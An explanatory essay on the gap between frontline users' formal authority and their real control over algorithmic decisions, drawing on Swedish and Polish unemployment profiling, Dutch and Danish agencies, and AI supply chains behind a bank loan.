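# Nominal and actual control over algorithmic decisions: frontline users, developers and the liability of the last human actor

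## What is the difference between nominal and actual control?

Algorithms help caseworkers allot places in job programmes, doctors read scans, claims reviewers approve or refuse treatment, and loan officers grant credit. These users usually have nominal control over the decision, meaning the formal right to accept, change or reject the algorithm's output. Actual control is the ability to understand the decision, foresee its result and change it. A user can have nominal control but little actual control, because other people choose the data, the cut-off scores and the working routine long before a case reaches the user. This gap matters most when a decision does harm, because someone then has to answer for it and only the user's signature is on it.

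The frontline user receives the system's output on a case and formally decides the case. The developer designs, trains or configures the system, and may be a vendor, an in-house team or a ministry. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the conditions in which its staff work with it. The decision subject is the person the decision concerns.

### The parts of a decision

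Sweden's Public Employment Service introduced a profiling tool in 2020 to help decide which unemployed people should get a place in Prepare and Match, a scheme of coaching and training run by outside providers. A caseworker met the jobseeker, usually remotely, with the tool's recommendation on her screen. The tool classed the jobseeker as close enough to the job market to search alone, suited to Prepare and Match, or far enough from the job market to need more intensive help. The caseworker then made the formal decision. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) describes this first version of the tool, which the agency replaced in April 2023. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) adds detail on how it ran in 2022.

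Developers usually choose the past cases a predictive system is built from and the outcome it predicts, within the limits of the deployer's records. In Sweden the past cases were 1.1 million profiles of jobseekers, collected over ten years, and the outcome was employment within six months. The tool therefore estimated who would find work soon, not who would gain from the programme. The records were also poor. A manual check at the agency, which Rambjer cites, found that 20–25 per cent of case files mentioned a job or full-time studies missing from the register.

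The input fields are the facts about a new case that go into the calculation. Developers decide which fields to include, and the decision subject or the frontline user fills in some of them. The Swedish tool took 26 inputs, including age, education, earlier spells of unemployment, and the income and unemployment levels of the jobseeker's postal area, but not the jobseeker's own view of how much help she needed. Developers also choose the model, which is the formula that turns the inputs into a number called the score. The Swedish tool used a neural network, whose many interacting calculations even specialists find hard to follow. Nobody sets the score directly, since it follows from the model and the inputs.

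A score affects a decision only once someone sets a threshold, the cut-off at which the score becomes a category or an action. The deployer usually sets it, often with a budget in mind. The Swedish agency based its thresholds partly on available resources and volume goals, and it changed them. Until 7 September 2022, most jobseekers had to be out of work for 250 days before the tool could recommend Prepare and Match. From 8 September, the requirement was 180 days, so someone seven months out of work could become eligible for a recommendation overnight. The system also randomly reversed some recommendations close to a threshold so that the agency could later measure the programme's effect.

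The frontline user sees only as much of this as the screen shows, and the developer usually designs the screen on the deployer's instructions. Swedish caseworkers saw the recommended category and a ranked list of ten factors, but not the score or its distance from a threshold. The caseworker manuals that Berman and colleagues studied did not mention thresholds.

Management normally sets both the default, which is what happens when the user does nothing special, and the rule for overrides, which are user decisions that depart from the output. Swedish guidelines told caseworkers to generally follow the recommendation. A caseworker needed approval from a special group within the agency to give a Prepare and Match place to someone for whom the tool had not recommended one, but she only had to record a reason to withhold a place that the tool had recommended. According to Rambjer, she could choose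 freely between searching alone and intensive help. How much control her formal right to override gave her therefore depended on the direction in which she wanted to depart from the recommendation.

Legislatures and courts establish the right to appeal, which is the last step, but much of its practical value depends on what the deployer tells the decision subject. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic analysis of the Swedish agency's decision letters, notes that jobseekers who got a negative decision received written reasons only on request. They also did not learn how close they had come to a threshold. Berman and colleagues argue that without this information, a person can hardly judge whether an appeal has a chance.

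The deployment architecture is the way an organisation builds a system into its work. It consists of the screen, the default, the override rule and the choice of which cases reach a person. Two agencies could run the same model with the same thresholds and leave their caseworkers with very different amounts of control.

### What counts as control

*Taming Artificial Intelligence* by Grote, Parker and Crowston, a work of management theory that draws on psychology, defines control as having three elements: transparency (insight into what is going on), predictability (the ability to tell what will follow) and influence. A right to change the output gives a user some influence, which is only one of these elements.

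A user can have one element and lack the others. Suppose the Swedish caseworker notices that a jobseeker's file understates his work experience. She may correct the field and run the tool again, so she has influence. But because the score and the thresholds are hidden, she cannot tell whether the correction will move him into another category. If it does, she cannot say what caused the change.

Berman and colleagues give the example of two long-term unemployed jobseekers whose estimated chances of finding work are 5 and 45 per cent. The tool classifies both as too far from the job market. A caseworker who disagreed would have good reason to contest the recommendation for the jobseeker at 45 per cent, who is close to the threshold, and much less reason to contest the other, but the two recommendations look alike on her screen.

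A system can be transparent and predictable to an official who has no influence over its decisions. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes an example from Dutch traffic enforcement. Under a system introduced in 1990, cameras recorded speeding cars and a computer network issued fixed fines. An official could understand the rule completely and predict the fine exactly. But if a driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, the law no longer allowed the public prosecutor to reduce the fine, as prosecutors once had. Predictability can also occur without transparency or influence. After some years, a user may know what a system will output for a certain sort of applicant but have no idea why.

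*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition takes into account who chose the goal, which the three elements leave out. A caseworker with a fully transparent tool and full discretion in every case might still be allocating a number of places that her agency had fixed. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so "a human is in control" can be true of the agency's management and false of the caseworker. The three elements are easier to use for judging a single decision, because anyone can check them against a screen and a rulebook. Who chose the goal becomes a pressing question when someone must answer for a whole pattern of decisions.

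### From street-level to system-level bureaucrats

Scholars of public administration traditionally worried that frontline officials had too much control. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion within the rules. Lipsky argued that their decisions, their routines and the methods they invent to cope with pressure at work in effect become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

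Bovens and Zouridis traced how computers changed the work of such officials at the Dutch agency for student grants. In the early days, staff knew many of the applicants and judged them as they saw fit. A department head who saw a student arrive by car might decide that the student could pay for his own education. Officials gave women less than men on the ground that women could sew their own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step of a process requires standard inputs from the steps before it, so standardisation spread backwards from the printed decision to the assessment and then to data collection. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms,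 the computer produced the decision, and a person assessed the case only if the student lodged a formal objection.

On this account, the officials' discretion moved to "system-level bureaucrats", the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn statutes into software. They must decide what a vague term means and which definition to use. Their decisions then apply to every applicant, whereas a street-level official who misread a rule would get only her own cases wrong. In one instance, the designers built one reading of the travel expense rules into the grants software, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

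There are good reasons for the change. An expert system cannot be swayed by seeing who came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research from comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. Later users of their claim sometimes forget that it rests on two Dutch cases and covers large agencies that process thousands of files under if-then rules. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way.

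*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the shift had gone further. In 2014 computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child-benefit cases and settled about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year. Officials handled the rest but did not choose them, and fraud-risk rules in the software selected which tax returns they saw. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small team of software developers worked in a separate building and proposed new applications to management. The team steered much of what the agency built, although formal authority stayed with ministers and senior managers. This suggests that nominal control extends beyond the front line. A manager who approves an application she could not have designed is in much the same position as a caseworker who approves a recommendation.

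Other research suggests that discretion does not always pass from frontline staff to programmers. Zouridis and colleagues themselves report a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that staff in such agencies kept room for interpretation and that the technology concealed it. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) shows that the ministry made most of the important choices in Poland's profiling of the unemployed. A weaker claim still holds, that much of the discretion over a case is exercised before the case exists, by people who will never meet the applicant, though researchers have to establish who those people are for each system.

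### Accountability, liability and blame

Bovens and Zouridis asked to whom the designers of such systems answer for their choices. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens later defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and much of the literature uses this definition. The actor has a duty to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be an employer, a professional body, a regulator, a court or the public at large.

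*An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that the exchange mostly takes place after the event, even when the actor has prepared for it. This is awkward for a frontline user who could not see why the system made its recommendation when she approved it, because she will have no better explanation to offer six months later.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. It can fall on a party that did nothing wrong itself, such as an employer that must pay for an employee's mistake. Blame is the judgement that someone is at fault, and anyone can make it without a hearing, a rule or any power to act on it.

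An employment agency might wrongly refuse a woman a place in a programme, leaving her out of work for another year. Her family may put all the blame on the caseworker whose name is on the decision. The caseworker's manager may demand an explanation, which makes the caseworker partly accountable. A court may order the agency to pay, in which case the agency, not the caseworker, is liable.

### Two kinds of mismatch

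According to Grote and colleagues, a person may be accountable without having control, or have control without being accountable.

The Swedish decision letters show that accountability without control can look ordinary. Each carried a caseworker's signature and a paragraph of reasons, which software generated and the agency told caseworkers not to change. The paragraph listed the factors that had supposedly counted most. The developers had coded the length of current unemployment to come first every time, whatever its weight for that person, and they ranked the other factors by a method that only approximates the neural network's workings and can misstate them. Being accountable means having to justify a decision, and the caseworker did so in words she had not written and could not check. She was the last human actor, the last person to approve a decision before it takes effect. The researcher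 Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where such a person takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

Control without accountability is harder to see. The people who chose the six-month outcome, or who moved the threshold in September 2022, did not sign letters to jobseekers. They may have answered to their own managers, but a jobseeker who did not know that the threshold existed could hardly ask who had moved it.

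One mismatch can produce the other when a party with control passes accountability to someone without control. This can happen unintentionally. It is enough to have a rule that the caseworker decides and a guideline that she should mostly follow the tool.

Grote and colleagues argue that both mismatches make bad outcomes more likely. People who are accountable but lack control have a motive to prevent harm but can do little about it, while people who have control but aren't accountable may serve only their own interests. They offer this as a proposition for others to test, and the support they cite is older and indirect. Hall and colleagues (2006) found that accountability causes less stress in people who have more say over their own work. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on judgement and concluded that accountability reduces a bias only in people who understand the bias and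 its effects. If that finding carries over to algorithmic tools, making caseworkers more accountable will not by itself improve their decisions, because they still cannot see where the tool goes wrong.

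## What has been decided before the user sees a case?

The choices of predicted outcome, input fields, weights and threshold apply to every case, whereas a frontline user can depart from the result only in the case before her. An invented benefits agency makes the effects of these choices easy to follow because the true answer for every claim is known. Poland's system for profiling the unemployed, which ran from 2014 to 2019, is a real example of the same choices, and its formula became public after a court case.

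### The outcome and the past cases

Suppose the agency wants software that finds fraudulent claims. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and no agency records intentions. The developers need an outcome that is in the files, so they count a past claim as fraudulent if an investigator ordered the claimant to pay money back. This groups people who lied with people who misread a form. A caseworker may take a high score as a sign of dishonesty, although it only means that the claim resembles earlier ones that led to repayment orders. She can reject the score for one claimant, but she cannot make it measure dishonesty. Swedish caseworkers likewise could not change what their tool predicted, however carefully they assessed an individual jobseeker.

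The past cases used to build the model also limit the caseworker, because the agency knows the outcome only for claims that somebody investigated. If its investigators used to concentrate on self-employed claimants, most recorded repayments will come from the self-employed, and a model built on those records will tend to give them higher scores. Investigators will then look at more self-employed claimants and find more repayments among them, which will seem to confirm the model. The caseworker can hardly detect this from her own caseload, because it was selected in the same way.

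### Answer lists and weights

Software calculates only with the fields its developers created. Suppose a claimant reported a change of address late because she was in hospital, but the form offers only two reasons for lateness, "forgot" and "did not know the rule". The caseworker ticks the closer one. The hospital stay then does not affect the score, and a colleague who reviews the file a year later finds a record that looks complete.

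Weights are the points or multipliers that determine how much each answer counts. A caseworker who sees the questions but not the weights cannot tell which of her entries matter. She may spend five minutes on a question worth one point and hurry through one worth eight that will decide the result.

### A constructed example of a threshold

The agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. Flagged claims go to a caseworker, and the agency pays the others without review. Management can set a low threshold, which flags many claims, or a high one, which flags fewer.

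| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 300 |
| Honest claims flagged | 950 | 380 |
| All claims flagged | 1,350 | 680 |
| Fraudulent claims not flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Honest claims not flagged | 8,550 | 9,120 |

Moving the threshold changes the outcome for 670 claims, 100 of them fraudulent and 570 honest. The low threshold therefore puts 5.7 more honest claimants under suspicion for each additional fraudulent claim it catches. Deciding whether this is worthwhile takes more than statistics, because it depends on how much an investigation harms an honest person and how much a missed fraud costs. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgement for all 10,000 claimants.

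If management has chosen the low threshold and the caseworker overturns 4 per cent of the flags, she changes the result for 54 claims. Even if she is right every time, 896 honest claimants remain flagged. To change as many results as the move to the high threshold would, she would have to overturn 670 flags, about half of the total.

She can also correct errors only by taking people off the list, not by adding them, because the 100 fraudulent claims below the threshold never reach her. She may learn that about 30 per cent of the flagged claims are fraudulent, but she cannot work out how many frauds the system misses among the 8,650 claims that nobody opened. The Dutch tax officials whose cases the software selected worked under the same restriction.

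The comparison depends heavily on how often users override the flags. A caseworker who overturned 40 per cent of them, and chose well, would matter almost as much to honest claimants as the person who set the threshold. Whether real users come near that rate has to be measured, and the Polish case provides some figures.

### Poland's three profiles

When the Polish labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012, unemployment was 13.4 per cent and more than two million people were out of work. In 2011, fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people got a place in any training, job subsidy or similar programme. The law gave priority to groups at special risk, but these groups covered about 90 per cent of the unemployed, so staff in local employment offices in effect chose whom to help. The ministry could not give these offices orders, because they had belonged to local government since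 2000, but it could propose legislation and develop the software they used. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, it used both to regain influence over who got a place, at a time when increasing programme funding was not politically feasible.

From 2014, every unemployed person had to go through profiling or lose their unemployed status. Profiling placed each person in one of three profiles. People in profile I, whom the tool rated as highly employable, got job placement and, in justified cases, some other help. People in profile II had access to the widest range of programmes but faced penalties for refusing to cooperate. People in profile III had no right to the regular programmes, and few offices ran the special programmes that the law provided for them.

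The profile also affected how often a person saw staff afterwards. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes one office where counsellors met some people in profile II once a week and some in profile III only twice a year. But profile III came with free health insurance and no duty to look for work, so not everyone assigned to it would have wanted to leave.

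The tool had 24 questions, eight of which the software answered from the register, including age, sex, education and time out of work. A counsellor, the frontline user, entered the other 16 answers during an interview. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant lower employability. The software grouped the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to take a job, and added them up. It then multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries. Counsellors saw a recommended profile but not the formula behind it. They could accept the recommendation without explanation but had to justify any change in writing. An on-screen message also reminded them that the system registered every change.

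The ministry refused to disclose the formula, arguing that the unemployed would use it to cheat. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, sued, and in April 2016 an administrative court ruled that the formula was public information. Researchers could then see how many points each answer carried. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* that, out of a possible 155 points, a total above 22 led to profile II and a total above 59 to profile III. Being a woman added 1 point, being 50 or over added 5, two years or more without work added 6, having no more than lower-secondary education added 8, and speaking no foreign language added 7.

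A woman who met all of these criteria had 27 points before her interview began. Nothing she said could put her in profile I, and she was nearly halfway to profile III. A healthy male graduate of 30 who had just lost his job could start from zero. The counsellor could influence only the points added in the interview.

### What the points measured

Most countries that profile the unemployed try to predict who will stay out of work for a long time. Researchers can check these predictions against what happened. The Polish ministry instead chose a psychometric model, the kind psychologists use to measure intelligence. It treats a person's answers as signs of a hidden trait, here "employment potential".

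*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* ("Do algorithms mislead"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) shows why this was a mistake. A psychometric model assumes that the trait causes the answers. Mathematical ability does affect how many sums a pupil gets right, but distance from the labour market does not cause a person to be 52 years old or to live in a remote village. The designers also never tested whether the scores measured anything real, so a counsellor who doubted a profile had no outcome to check it against.

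The weights had a similarly weak connection to people's chances of finding work. The designers repeatedly changed the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of questions vary together. For the readiness questions, the changes raised alpha from 0.395 in the 2013 pilot to above 0.7, the threshold psychologists commonly look for. But alpha does not show whether an answer carries the right number of points. Under the final scoring, speaking no foreign language counted for more than three times as much as having been out of work for 12 to 24 months, which carried 2 points.

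The answer lists did not cover everything that unemployed people said in interviews. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had more than 20 possible answers but no option for "other". Homelessness and a criminal record were not on the list, although unemployed people mentioned both. In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one counsellor at each of 190 offices, and 61 per cent of the counsellors said they heard answers that the lists did not cover in at least half of their interviews.

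Another question was what the person could do to improve her chances. The ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a good sign, and one of the good answers was taking a job without a contract. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out, the Polish Labour Code requires a written contract, so the tool rewarded people for giving up a legal protection. The unemployed person could not see the options because the ministry advised counsellors to conceal them.

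### A split fixed in advance

Under the statute, help should be appropriate to each person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider but did not weight them or set the boundaries between the profiles. Formally, then, a counsellor was to weigh the factors in each case.

An internal ministry report of 2013 set the aim of dividing the unemployed as nearly as possible in the proportions 20–60–20, and justified this by "practical, economic and strategic considerations". The designers tried versions of the formula on data from the pilot until one produced that split, without first investigating how many people needed which kind of help. They set the boundary between profiles II and III so that about a fifth of the unemployed would fall into profile III, as the ministry wanted. However carefully a counsellor studied a jobseeker's needs, the recommendation on her screen came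 from a calculation designed to meet a quota.

The ministry later changed the target to 15–70–15 and had the formula adjusted to match. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the new version came into use in 2015, long after parliament had finished work on the law, and neither parliament nor the public knew about it. The ministry estimated in its documents that the change would move more than 10 per cent of the unemployed to a different category, "a group of hundreds of thousands of people".

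The ministry met neither target. At the end of each year from 2015 to 2019, about 2 per cent of the unemployed were in profile I, 63–68 per cent in profile II and 29–35 per cent in profile III, which was about twice as large as the ministry had planned. The designers had set the boundaries using the pilot and five months of early profiling, so the planned split depended on later answers resembling those data. Either the unemployed population changed or counsellors began to fill in the questionnaire differently, but it is impossible to tell which from the published figures. The ministry could move the boundaries whenever it liked but could not fully predict the result, which suggests that developers' own control has limits.

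### How often counsellors changed a profile

Sources give two figures for the override rate. The lower one comes from the ministry's records for the first half-year, when counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of the recommended profiles. *Poland*, Jędrzej Niklas's article for AlgorithmWatch, reports this as "just under 1 in 100". About half of all counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but in nearly a third of the offices nobody had changed any. The higher figure, "below 4 per cent", is given by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, who take it from *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022).

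The figures are consistent. The first covers the opening months, when offices had to profile everyone already on their books as well as newcomers, and the average interview took about five minutes. In November 2014 the ministry tried to encourage corrections, partly by adding a list of ready-made justifications. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections probably became more frequent in later years. The safest reading is that the rate rose from below 1 per cent but stayed below 4 per cent.

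Even the higher figure is small compared with the effect of the new target. A single adjustment of the formula was expected to move more than 10 per cent of the unemployed, while counsellors, acting case by case, corrected fewer than 4 per cent of profiles. The ratio of these percentages means little, because the first is a forecast about people on the register and the second is a share of completed profilings. But the order of magnitude agrees with the constructed example.

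The designers treated the low early rate of corrections as evidence that the profiles were right, instead of properly testing whether the tool measured what it should. Yet the ministry's reports from the same period acknowledged that staff avoided making corrections. The right to override thus did some harm to the people it was meant to protect, because the designers assumed that counsellors who left a profile uncorrected agreed with it.

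The low override rate can have several causes, and the 2019 survey helps to separate them. When a profile seemed wrong to them, about 18 per cent of counsellors said they always corrected it, 40 per cent said they usually did, and 33 per cent said they usually or always let it stand. These are self-reports, and people tend to describe themselves as conscientious. But if the figures are even roughly true, simple obedience cannot explain all of the low override rate. Many counsellors must seldom have thought a profile wrong by the time it appeared, or must have dealt with the problem earlier.

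There is good evidence that some caseworkers influenced the result earlier, through the answers they entered. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that this sometimes happened, and AlgorithmWatch adds that some decisions were adjusted to what the unemployed person hoped for. The interviews in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's earlier article show how much discretion counsellors had in recording answers. One counsellor recorded a homeless person's obstacle as "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and as a lack of "job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Counsellors also rephrased questions, skipped some whose answers they thought they knew, and decided whether "I would move abroad if the pay were good" counted as readiness to move.

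This is the best objection to treating the override rate as a measure of the user's control. The system recorded when a counsellor changed a profile, but an answer chosen to produce a particular profile could not be told apart from any other, so the 4 per cent leaves out an unknown amount of influence. A counsellor with a few years' experience may have known well which answers led to which profile. Still, she could influence only the questionnaire answers, and could not remove the 27 points that a jobseeker had from the register, move a boundary or create a place in a programme.

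Her influence also disadvantaged the jobseeker, who saw neither the options nor the one the counsellor ticked. The counsellor gave a written reason for an override but not for steering an answer, so nobody could hold her accountable for the control she exercised by steering.

### Who made the choices

The ministry developed the questionnaire and the formula itself, probably to save money. Its team consisted of officials from its labour market department, together with managers and frontline staff from eight employment offices. Team members told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur that they came up with the questions and the first scores by brainstorming and arguing. A statistician joined later, but only to make the questionnaire more reliable and calibrate the formula to proportions the ministry had already chosen. The ministry's leadership made the most important choices, and the employment services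 had the next most influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur therefore reject the usual picture, in which programmers and data analysts gain power at the expense of politicians.

The software could not have been a translation of the law, because most of it existed before the law did. The team had a first version with scores in January 2013 and a final paper version in December. The ministry published its draft of the regulation, with the list of factors to consider, on 30 December 2013, and parliament passed the statute in March 2014. One participant recalled that the draft law was secret and that "we did some things a bit in the dark".

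The participants had reasons they were willing to defend. The ministry wanted offices across the country to apply the same criteria, and according to a 2015 internal report, the tool greatly reduced variation between employees. Staff on the team believed that many people registered only for health insurance, and they saw profile III as a way to stop spending time on those people. One team member described the tool as an improvement on a bad law that nobody could change at the time.

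So a few frontline workers helped decide how the system would treat everyone, which is far more control than any counsellor had over a single recommendation. Their colleagues in the other offices, more than 300 of them, received the result. The finding is limited because the Polish formula was simple addition and multiplication, which officials could draw up themselves. Technical staff may have a larger part in a system that learns its weights from data.

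### The ruling and the withdrawal

In 2016 Poland's human rights ombudsman asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review two features of the scheme (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016). The law gave people no adequate way to challenge their profile, and it let the minister decide what personal data the profiling would use.

On 6 June 2018, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), five judges upheld the complaint about data. They did so because the Polish constitution requires rules on processing personal data to be set out in a statute, and these were in a ministerial regulation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that the judges also observed that the questionnaire modified the regulation's list of factors, although no generally binding law contained the questionnaire.

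The ombudsman lost on the other complaint. The Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) held, and restated in a later order, that the lack of a separate appeal against the profile was compatible with the constitutional rights to a court and to an appeal. The successful ground was therefore procedural and did not concern the weights, the quota or the rarity of corrections. Parliament could have copied the list of data into the statute without bringing the formula any closer to the law's stated aims.

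The government gave up the scheme instead. Flaszyńska (2020) names the ruling as the main reason and an evaluation among the employment offices as another. AlgorithmWatch reports that in a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent thought the system should change. The Supreme Audit Office, which reviews public spending, had also found that the tool could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

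Parliament passed the repeal on 26 April 2019, and profiling ended that year. The official reasons for the bill, published by the Sejm (the lower house), still stated that the counsellor who conducted the interview made the final decision on the profile.

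## How much do developers themselves control?

Polish officials built their profiling tool from simple arithmetic, but its results still didn't match the proportions they had planned. Developers who train a neural network or build on a model run by another company can find it much harder to predict what their system will do. The control that a frontline user lacks may therefore belong to a company she has never heard of, and nobody may hold part of that control.

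### Three levels of adaptivity

Grote and colleagues relate control to a system's "autonomous adaptivity", which is how far it learns and changes by itself. At each of three levels, they separate accountability for outcomes, such as a wrong refusal, from accountability for how the system functions. In the table, parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Level | Typical system | Who controls outcomes | Who answers for outcomes | Who answers for functioning |
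|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Written rules, or a trained model with few parameters | Users | Users | Developers |
| Medium | A trained model with many parameters that no longer learns | Developers in part, users at best in part | Developers | Developers |
| High | A deep neural network that keeps learning from new data | Developers in part | Developers | Developers, or their senior management |

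At the low level, users can follow and correct the calculation if developers explain it to them. At the medium level, the calculation is too complex for most users, but developers can keep it stable and restrict where it runs. At the high level, even developers cannot fully understand or predict the system. Grote and colleagues would still hold developers accountable for outcomes, because accountability gives them a motive to use whatever influence they have left. Senior management is accountable for how the system functions when developers cannot get adequate control, for instance because managers want a product at the limit of what is possible and do not provide for proper testing.

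All these assignments are conditional, since people should answer only for what they have the means to control. The Polish tool was as simple as any system at the low level and could have been explained to counsellors, but the ministry hid the formula from them. On this theory, they should not have answered for the outcomes.

The level can also depend on whose perspective is taken. A company may train a language model, stop it from learning and sell access to it, which puts the model at the medium level. But if the company later replaces the model without asking a customer, the system changes for reasons she cannot see, much as if it were learning by itself.

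### Freezing and operating envelopes

Freezing a model means stopping it from learning once it performs well enough. The Danish Business Authority, which registers companies and checks their accounts, freezes its models. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) interviewed the agency's data scientists and caseworkers between 2018 and 2020 for *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*. These staff regularly reviewed how a model was doing and what new kinds of case had come in, and then retrained it. The agency had chosen this approach over models that learn from each document as it arrives.

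Freezing a model makes it more predictable, but it takes staff time and the model goes out of date. One caseworker recalled that bakeries had once committed a lot of fraud, but the same businesses had since switched to selling flowers or making computers. A frozen model trained on the old cases would keep flagging bakeries.

An operating envelope is a set of limits on the conditions in which a system may act. The idea comes from robotics, where stripes on a factory floor mark the area a robot arm can reach, so that people stay out. The Danish agency needed an envelope for a model that checked whether documents carried a signature. An outside evaluator gave the model a photograph of a wooden toy animal, and it classified the toy as a signed document. The model had been trained only on documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The agency added a filter that rejects pictures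 of anything other than a paper document before they reach the model.

An envelope protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of, and in this case an outsider with a toy found one that the agency had missed. The agency's other safeguard was a caseworker who checked the result. She could see for herself whether the page was signed, so it did not matter that nobody could explain how the neural network reached its result. Caseworkers could also move the threshold of some models or switch them off, which gave them far more control than Swedish or Polish caseworkers had.

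This arrangement suits tasks where a person can check the answer by looking, which she can't do with a forecast that a company will go bankrupt. The favourable account also comes mostly from people who built or used the models, and the agency provided half the funding for one of the researchers, a doctoral student.

Even this careful agency depended on code it had not written. It read identity documents with PassportEye, a ready-made software library that at first gave very bad results because it was sensitive to the angle of the photograph. The data scientists worked around this by rotating the images. One of them said that importing a library instead of writing it yourself was perhaps one of the risky parts of the work.

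### The supply chain behind one loan

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for a loan. A credit bureau, the data supplier, sends the bank his repayment record and credit score. The bank, the deployer, uses lending software from an integrator, a firm that combines other companies' components into a product. The software sends the electrician's bank statements to a language model with a prompt (a written instruction) to estimate his regular monthly income. A foundation-model provider trained this general-purpose model, and a cloud service runs it. The software turns the income estimate and the credit score into a rating out of 100. The bank has set the threshold at 60, and the electrician gets 57. The software recommends refusal, and the loan officer confirms it.

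The same application would have scored 64 in March. Over the summer, the provider replaced the model with one that estimates income better on average but treats irregular customer payments as one-off income. It therefore underestimates what many self-employed people earn.

| Party | Can change | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | The repayment record and credit score | Its own records and scoring formula | The income estimate and the bank's threshold |
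| Foundation-model provider | The model, its safety filters and its retirement date | How it trained and tested the model | What the bank does with the estimate |
| Cloud service | The hardware, the serving software and any filters it adds | The number of requests and technical faults | Why the model gave a particular estimate |
| Integrator | The prompt, the rating formula and what the log records | The statements sent and the estimate returned | How the provider trained or altered the model |
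| Bank | The threshold, the override rule and the choice of software | Ratings, refusals and repayments | The prompt and model version, unless its contract gives access |
| Loan officer | This one decision | The applicant's file and the recommendation | The threshold, prompt and model behind the recommendation |

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls such an arrangement an algorithmic supply chain, in which several organisations, linked by flows of data, together produce a result. It calls the point beyond which a party cannot see the "accountability horizon", which is often only one or two steps away. The provider that replaced the model does not know that a bank now turns away more electricians, and the bank may notice the refusals without knowing that the model was replaced. This also weakens risk assessments, because a good assessment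 requires knowing how the model was made and how it is used, and often no party knows both.

The loan is an example of the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The provider improved its model on average, the integrator's prompt worked in testing, and the bank's threshold made sense in March. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, when teams were already building software from other people's components. Cobbe and colleagues argue that online services make it worse. The owner of an online service can change or withdraw it after the sale, whereas a firm that bought a component on a disc could keep using that version. Standard contracts reserve this right for the provider and disclaim its accountability for what happens through the service.

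But the parties involved are not equally powerful. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a provider with many customers depends little on any one of them, though each may depend heavily on the provider. Some parties, such as the credit bureau in this example, contributed nothing to the fall from 64 to 57. Listing what each party could change narrows the search considerably, but it doesn't settle what the law requires of each.

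In other cases the error originates at the credit bureau. In March 2022 faulty code at Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, led to inaccurate scores for hundreds of thousands of people, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025). The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2025) found that Equifax had supplied these scores to lenders and others, and traced the error to "test code" on a live scoring server. It ordered a $15 million penalty, which also covered Equifax's poor handling of consumer disputes. A loan officer who refused someone because of such a score had the formal right to decide otherwise, but probably could not have known that the score was wrong.

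### Models that change after the bank has chosen them

A hosted model runs on computers that the provider or a cloud service controls, and customers reach it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software specifies the model by name. The name can be an alias for whichever version the provider currently recommends, or it can identify one fixed version. Choosing a fixed version is called pinning.

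*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers and seven hosting services publish about such changes. All nine providers offered dated or numbered versions, and five documented a version that customers could pin. Only two published a list of which version each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A bank whose software used this alias would have received a series of different models without changing its code.

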